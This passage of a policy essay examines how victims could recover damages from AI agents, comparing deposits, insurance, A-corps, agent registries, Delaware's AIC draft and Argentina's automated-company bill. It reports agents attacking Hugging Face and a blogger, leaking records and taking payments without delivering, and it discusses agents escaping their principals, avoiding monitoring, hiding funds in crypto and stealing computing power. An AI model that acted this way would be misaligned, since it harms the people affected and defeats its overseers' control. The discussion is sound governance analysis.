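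Suppose the same agent sends the records of 200,000 people to a stranger, causing $2 million in damage. Restoring a backup can't make the records secret again. Recourse excludes leaks for this reason, along with irreversible transfers and harm to reputation. Even if it covered leaks, the customer would receive $1,000, and even the whole deposit would cover only 0.5% of the loss. A $2 million deposit would be enough, but few small operators could afford to lock up that much.

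Several agents could share one deposit to save money. In the simulation, a deposit worth ten full payouts covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) finds that using one deposit to back several obligations increases exposure to shared failures much as borrowing does. This is a serious problem for AI agents because most rely on three families of models, according to an index cited by Hu and colleagues. A flaw in one family could set off many claims on the same day.

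An insurer could cover more than the operator can deposit. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines escrow and collateral with an underwriter that pays losses up to a limit in return for a premium. But Hu and colleagues point out that insurers don't yet have the data to price such risks. An underwriter facing a $2 million loss would also probably want to know who runs the agent.

The 200,000 people would have a harder time than the customer, because they agreed to nothing and hold no claim on the deposit. In the system that Hua and colleagues designed, only someone who took part in the session and registered as a claimant can file a claim. Scott Shambaugh could not have filed one against the agent that attacked him in a blog post, nor could Hugging Face have filed one against OpenAI's agents. Designers could open deposits to claims from the public, but someone would then have to judge harms that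 no contract had defined.

### Beyond the monitor's reach

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The further an agent moves from the first setting, the fewer controls its own organisation can apply. Even a monitored system has gaps. Hua and colleagues' system can require a user to approve an exact command, but it can't check what the command then did.

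An operator who runs agents on private hardware can avoid monitoring altogether. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask very large users to prove that they monitor their agents, and that banks and websites could refuse agents without suitable safeguards. The dishonest seller in the wallet case is too small a cloud user for the first measure to apply. The second could work wherever the seller needs a bank or a marketplace, although an agent may avoid it by using the website the way a person would.

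Banks and websites that decide which agents may operate gain a good deal of power. Chan warns that users could be locked into approved agents that don't serve them well. Hu and colleagues play down the privacy concerns, arguing that agents have no privacy interests in the relevant sense. But when an agent reads someone's email and pays their bills, nearly all the information it could reveal is about that person. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use this information for surveillance.

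The monitor can also fail to act on a warning, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could not object at the time because it didn't know the monitoring existed. A marketplace might safely leave many small sellers unnamed if it holds their buyers' money and can stop the sellers' agents. Its users would then need to know who runs the marketplace and where to appeal its decisions.

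## Registration and liability when no principal can be found

Outside a marketplace, there may be no company to appeal to, and a credential may not lead to anyone who can answer for the agent. Suppose the operator in the wallet case was honest. The selling agent earns stablecoins, pays for its own server and model access, and runs without the operator's involvement. The operator dies, and the agent keeps taking orders. When the provider retires the agent's model, the agent still collects $300 payments but delivers nothing. Its credential, if it has one, names a dead person. The buyers might have a claim on the estate, but the heirs may not know the agent exists.

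Identity binding also works badly when agents hire or create other agents. A company's purchasing agent might hire a research agent, which then starts three more agents on rented machines. Even if every agent has a valid credential, the person it identifies may have had no part in the decision that caused harm. A new agent that makes its own cryptographic key may have no credential.

Hadfield and colleagues worry about agents that never had a human principal or have escaped from one. Such an agent might run on poorly monitored computers, earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden crypto wallets. This is still a prediction. A company started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a person who stayed anonymous started the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly report how their deployed models behave, including how often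 agents try to escape. These reports could give some warning.

### A company run by AIs

A name doesn't help the buyers in the first example much, because the named person is dead. They need a lasting entity that holds the money the agent earned. Arbel and colleagues likewise want the law to identify lasting agents (thick identity) as well as the humans behind them (thin identity).

They propose to supply both through the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable humans would have to own it, but AIs would run it. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The manager could then pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend $50 on data. The law would treat a contract, a loan application or a transfer of assets as the A-corp's act only if it carried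 the certificate.

If the selling agent had belonged to an A-corp, the buyers could sue the A-corp and collect from its earnings. Any order with the certificate would bind the A-corp, whichever copy of the agent took it. The human owner would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The certificate is less useful to victims who never made a contract with the A-corp. An agent can break into a network without presenting a certificate, so investigators would still have to trace the attack by technical means, perhaps through a server that the A-corp had paid for. Crypto is also hard to seize, because a blockchain carries out any transfer signed with the right key, whether or not the law recognises the transfer. A court would need the A-corp's keys, as the government did in the Bitfinex case, or help from a company that holds or issues the tokens.

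### Whether the threat of losing assets would work

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals without anyone designing them to. AIs need money and computing power, which the A-corp would own. Any AI with full use of the certificate could spend these on its own goals, so the manager would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would tend to waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would be lasting entities that respond rationally to liability.

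No A-corp exists, so the proposal is untested. It assumes that the manager can tell which AIs share its goals, which even the companies that build models cannot do reliably. It also assumes that agents respond to sanctions. Okamoto and colleagues observed this in some purchasing agents, but Hu and colleagues doubt that it holds in general. An agent with one urgent task may also lose nothing from a judgment that arrives two years after it has finished.

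Even an agent that responds perfectly to liability may take too many risks, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an A-corp has $10,000. Its manager can save $3,000 by skipping a security check, which creates a 1% chance of a $2 million data leak. The expected harm is $20,000, but the A-corp's expected loss is only 1% of $10,000, or $100, so it profits from skipping the check. Leaving aside future income, the A-corp would need to have more than $300,000 at stake for the check to be worthwhile, even if victims always sued and won. An insurer could correct this by charging for the full $20,000 of risk, but only if it knew the manager was skipping the check.

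### Registration by choice or by law

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry that would help to create such an insurance market. It has three tiers.

| Tier | What it involves | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | The legal system can see that the agent exists |
| Standard | A legal status with defined attributes | Legal protections, to encourage operators to join |
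| Full | A surety bond held by a blockchain program, and a contract that both people and software can read | Money for claims and an agreed way to settle disputes |

Werbach expects operators to register voluntarily because they would get limited liability, which protects their other assets if the agent causes harm. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and hold the people behind the agent personally liable if they abused this protection. The registry would give insurers the information they need to offer cover, and he expects the resulting market to sustain itself without government mandates.

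Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough and consider legal mandates. The incentive to register seems weak for the operators who cause the most concern, because an operator nobody can find already escapes liability, and registering would only make a lawsuit easier. An honest operator can already run an agent through an ordinary limited liability company, so the registry would have to offer something more.

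Customers might give agents a reason to register. As Hadfield and colleagues note, businesses may be reluctant to deal with an agent they can't sue for breach of contract. A registered agent with a bond could then win work that an unregistered one could not. The number of registrations would be a poor measure of success, though. Most entries in the ERC-8004 registries, where registering costs almost nothing, are placeholders.

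### Delaware's draft

Delaware, the legal home of more than a million businesses, may test a new legal entity for AI agents called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that an AIC would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Neither is neutral, because Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Delaware official who would run the trial and John Nay founded the firm building the system, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

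The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow trials of up to 24 months. Each AIC would have exactly one owner and an AI agent as its manager. During the trial, the owner would have to be a Delaware company or similar organisation, not an individual, and the AIC could deal only with other organisations. Before a transaction, the AIC would have to disclose its registration number, its owner's name and contact details, and where to complain. The owner would need to be able to shut the agent down, and the state could order the AIC dissolved.

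Victims would also get help proving their claims. The law would presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action, and the owner would have to keep the trial's records for at least two years after it ended. But records the state obtained would not be public. This is nearly the reverse of a public ledger, since customers would know whom to sue but outsiders would see little of what the agent did.

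The link to a human could still be weak. Applicants would have to name a contact person and disclose key staff members' criminal convictions, but the owner could be a shell company. Unless the state required more information, it might not learn who ultimately owned the AIC.

Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the owner would not be liable merely for owning an AIC that had enough capital when the harm occurred. The owner would be liable for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for allowing business they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital, but the draft gives no figure, so it is not yet clear how much a victim could expect to recover.

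The limit on the owner's liability may not hold. The owner would have to keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceeded its liabilities, including possible ones such as a pending lawsuit. Creditors could enforce this duty, which, read literally, could make the owner pay for a $2 million data leak. But another clause makes the AIC's debts solely its own, and a court would have to reconcile the two. Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, also doubts that the AIC would protect owners as intended. Jenkins objects to the law protecting them at all.

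Legislators have not yet voted on any of this. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that the bill would probably reach the state's General Assembly in 2027.

### Argentina's bill

President Javier Milei has promoted "non-human corporations" as part of a bill to replace Argentina's companies law of 1972. But the government's May draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "automated company" as an ordinary company whose routine work needs no employees because software does it. At least one person or organisation still has to contribute capital. The company must put "Automatizada" in its name and is liable with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause.

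The article on automated companies requires no minimum capital or insurance, so a company with an empty account could comply and leave victims unpaid. Victims could ask a court to disregard the company and hold its owners liable if the owners had used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. They would not have to prove intent to defraud, but the draft tells courts to use this power sparingly. The draft also bans hidden owners and the straw owners who lend them their names, and makes both liable without limit. This may deter some straw owners, but those with no money couldn't compensate victims.

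The bill also creates a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations, the kind of group that Ooki DAO claimed to be. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that each would need a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Members would have to identify themselves before acquiring a share.

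Milei argues that regulators could supervise a named legal structure more easily than software with no legal status. The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered that legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Another critic quoted in that article called the plan "programmed impunity". Officials told senators in June that the reform would not change the rules on civil and criminal liability, according to the Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. If so, the people who configure or supervise an agent could still be liable for their own conduct.

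A Senate committee took the bill up again in August and heard from specialists, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The bill was still a proposal on 2 October, according to Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but puts more emphasis on identifying their real owners and on human responsibility.

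### What existing law already covers

Hadfield and colleagues point out that courts can already apply negligence, property and corporate law to harm caused by agents, so victims do not always need a new kind of company to sue. They warn that giving agents legal personhood could let people evade liability by shifting it onto the agents.

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them professionally. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, providers must design systems that people can oversee and that log what they do. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Some of the Act's rules do not yet apply. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules in force, but a victim who wants damages generally has to rely on other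 laws.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The anonymous operator in Shambaugh's case could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense in a California court, but Shambaugh would first have to find that person.

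### People without control and agents without papers

These rules could also punish people who had little power over the outcome. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the FBI, the householder only approved a faster internet connection. A court might reasonably decide that the companies whose agents planned the intrusion could have foreseen it, but that the householder could not. The human representative of an Argentine decentralised organisation could be worse off, because they must sign documents but may be unable to change the software. Delaware's draft is fairer in this respect, because it requires the owner to be able to shut the agent down.

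Compulsory registration, like monitoring, would not reach an operator who runs an openly available model on private hardware, or any agents created by that operator's agent. Banks, marketplaces and cloud companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents. That might eventually stop the dead operator's selling agent, if its server company asked for a registration and got no answer. It would not stop an agent that can steal computing power or find a person willing to rent it.
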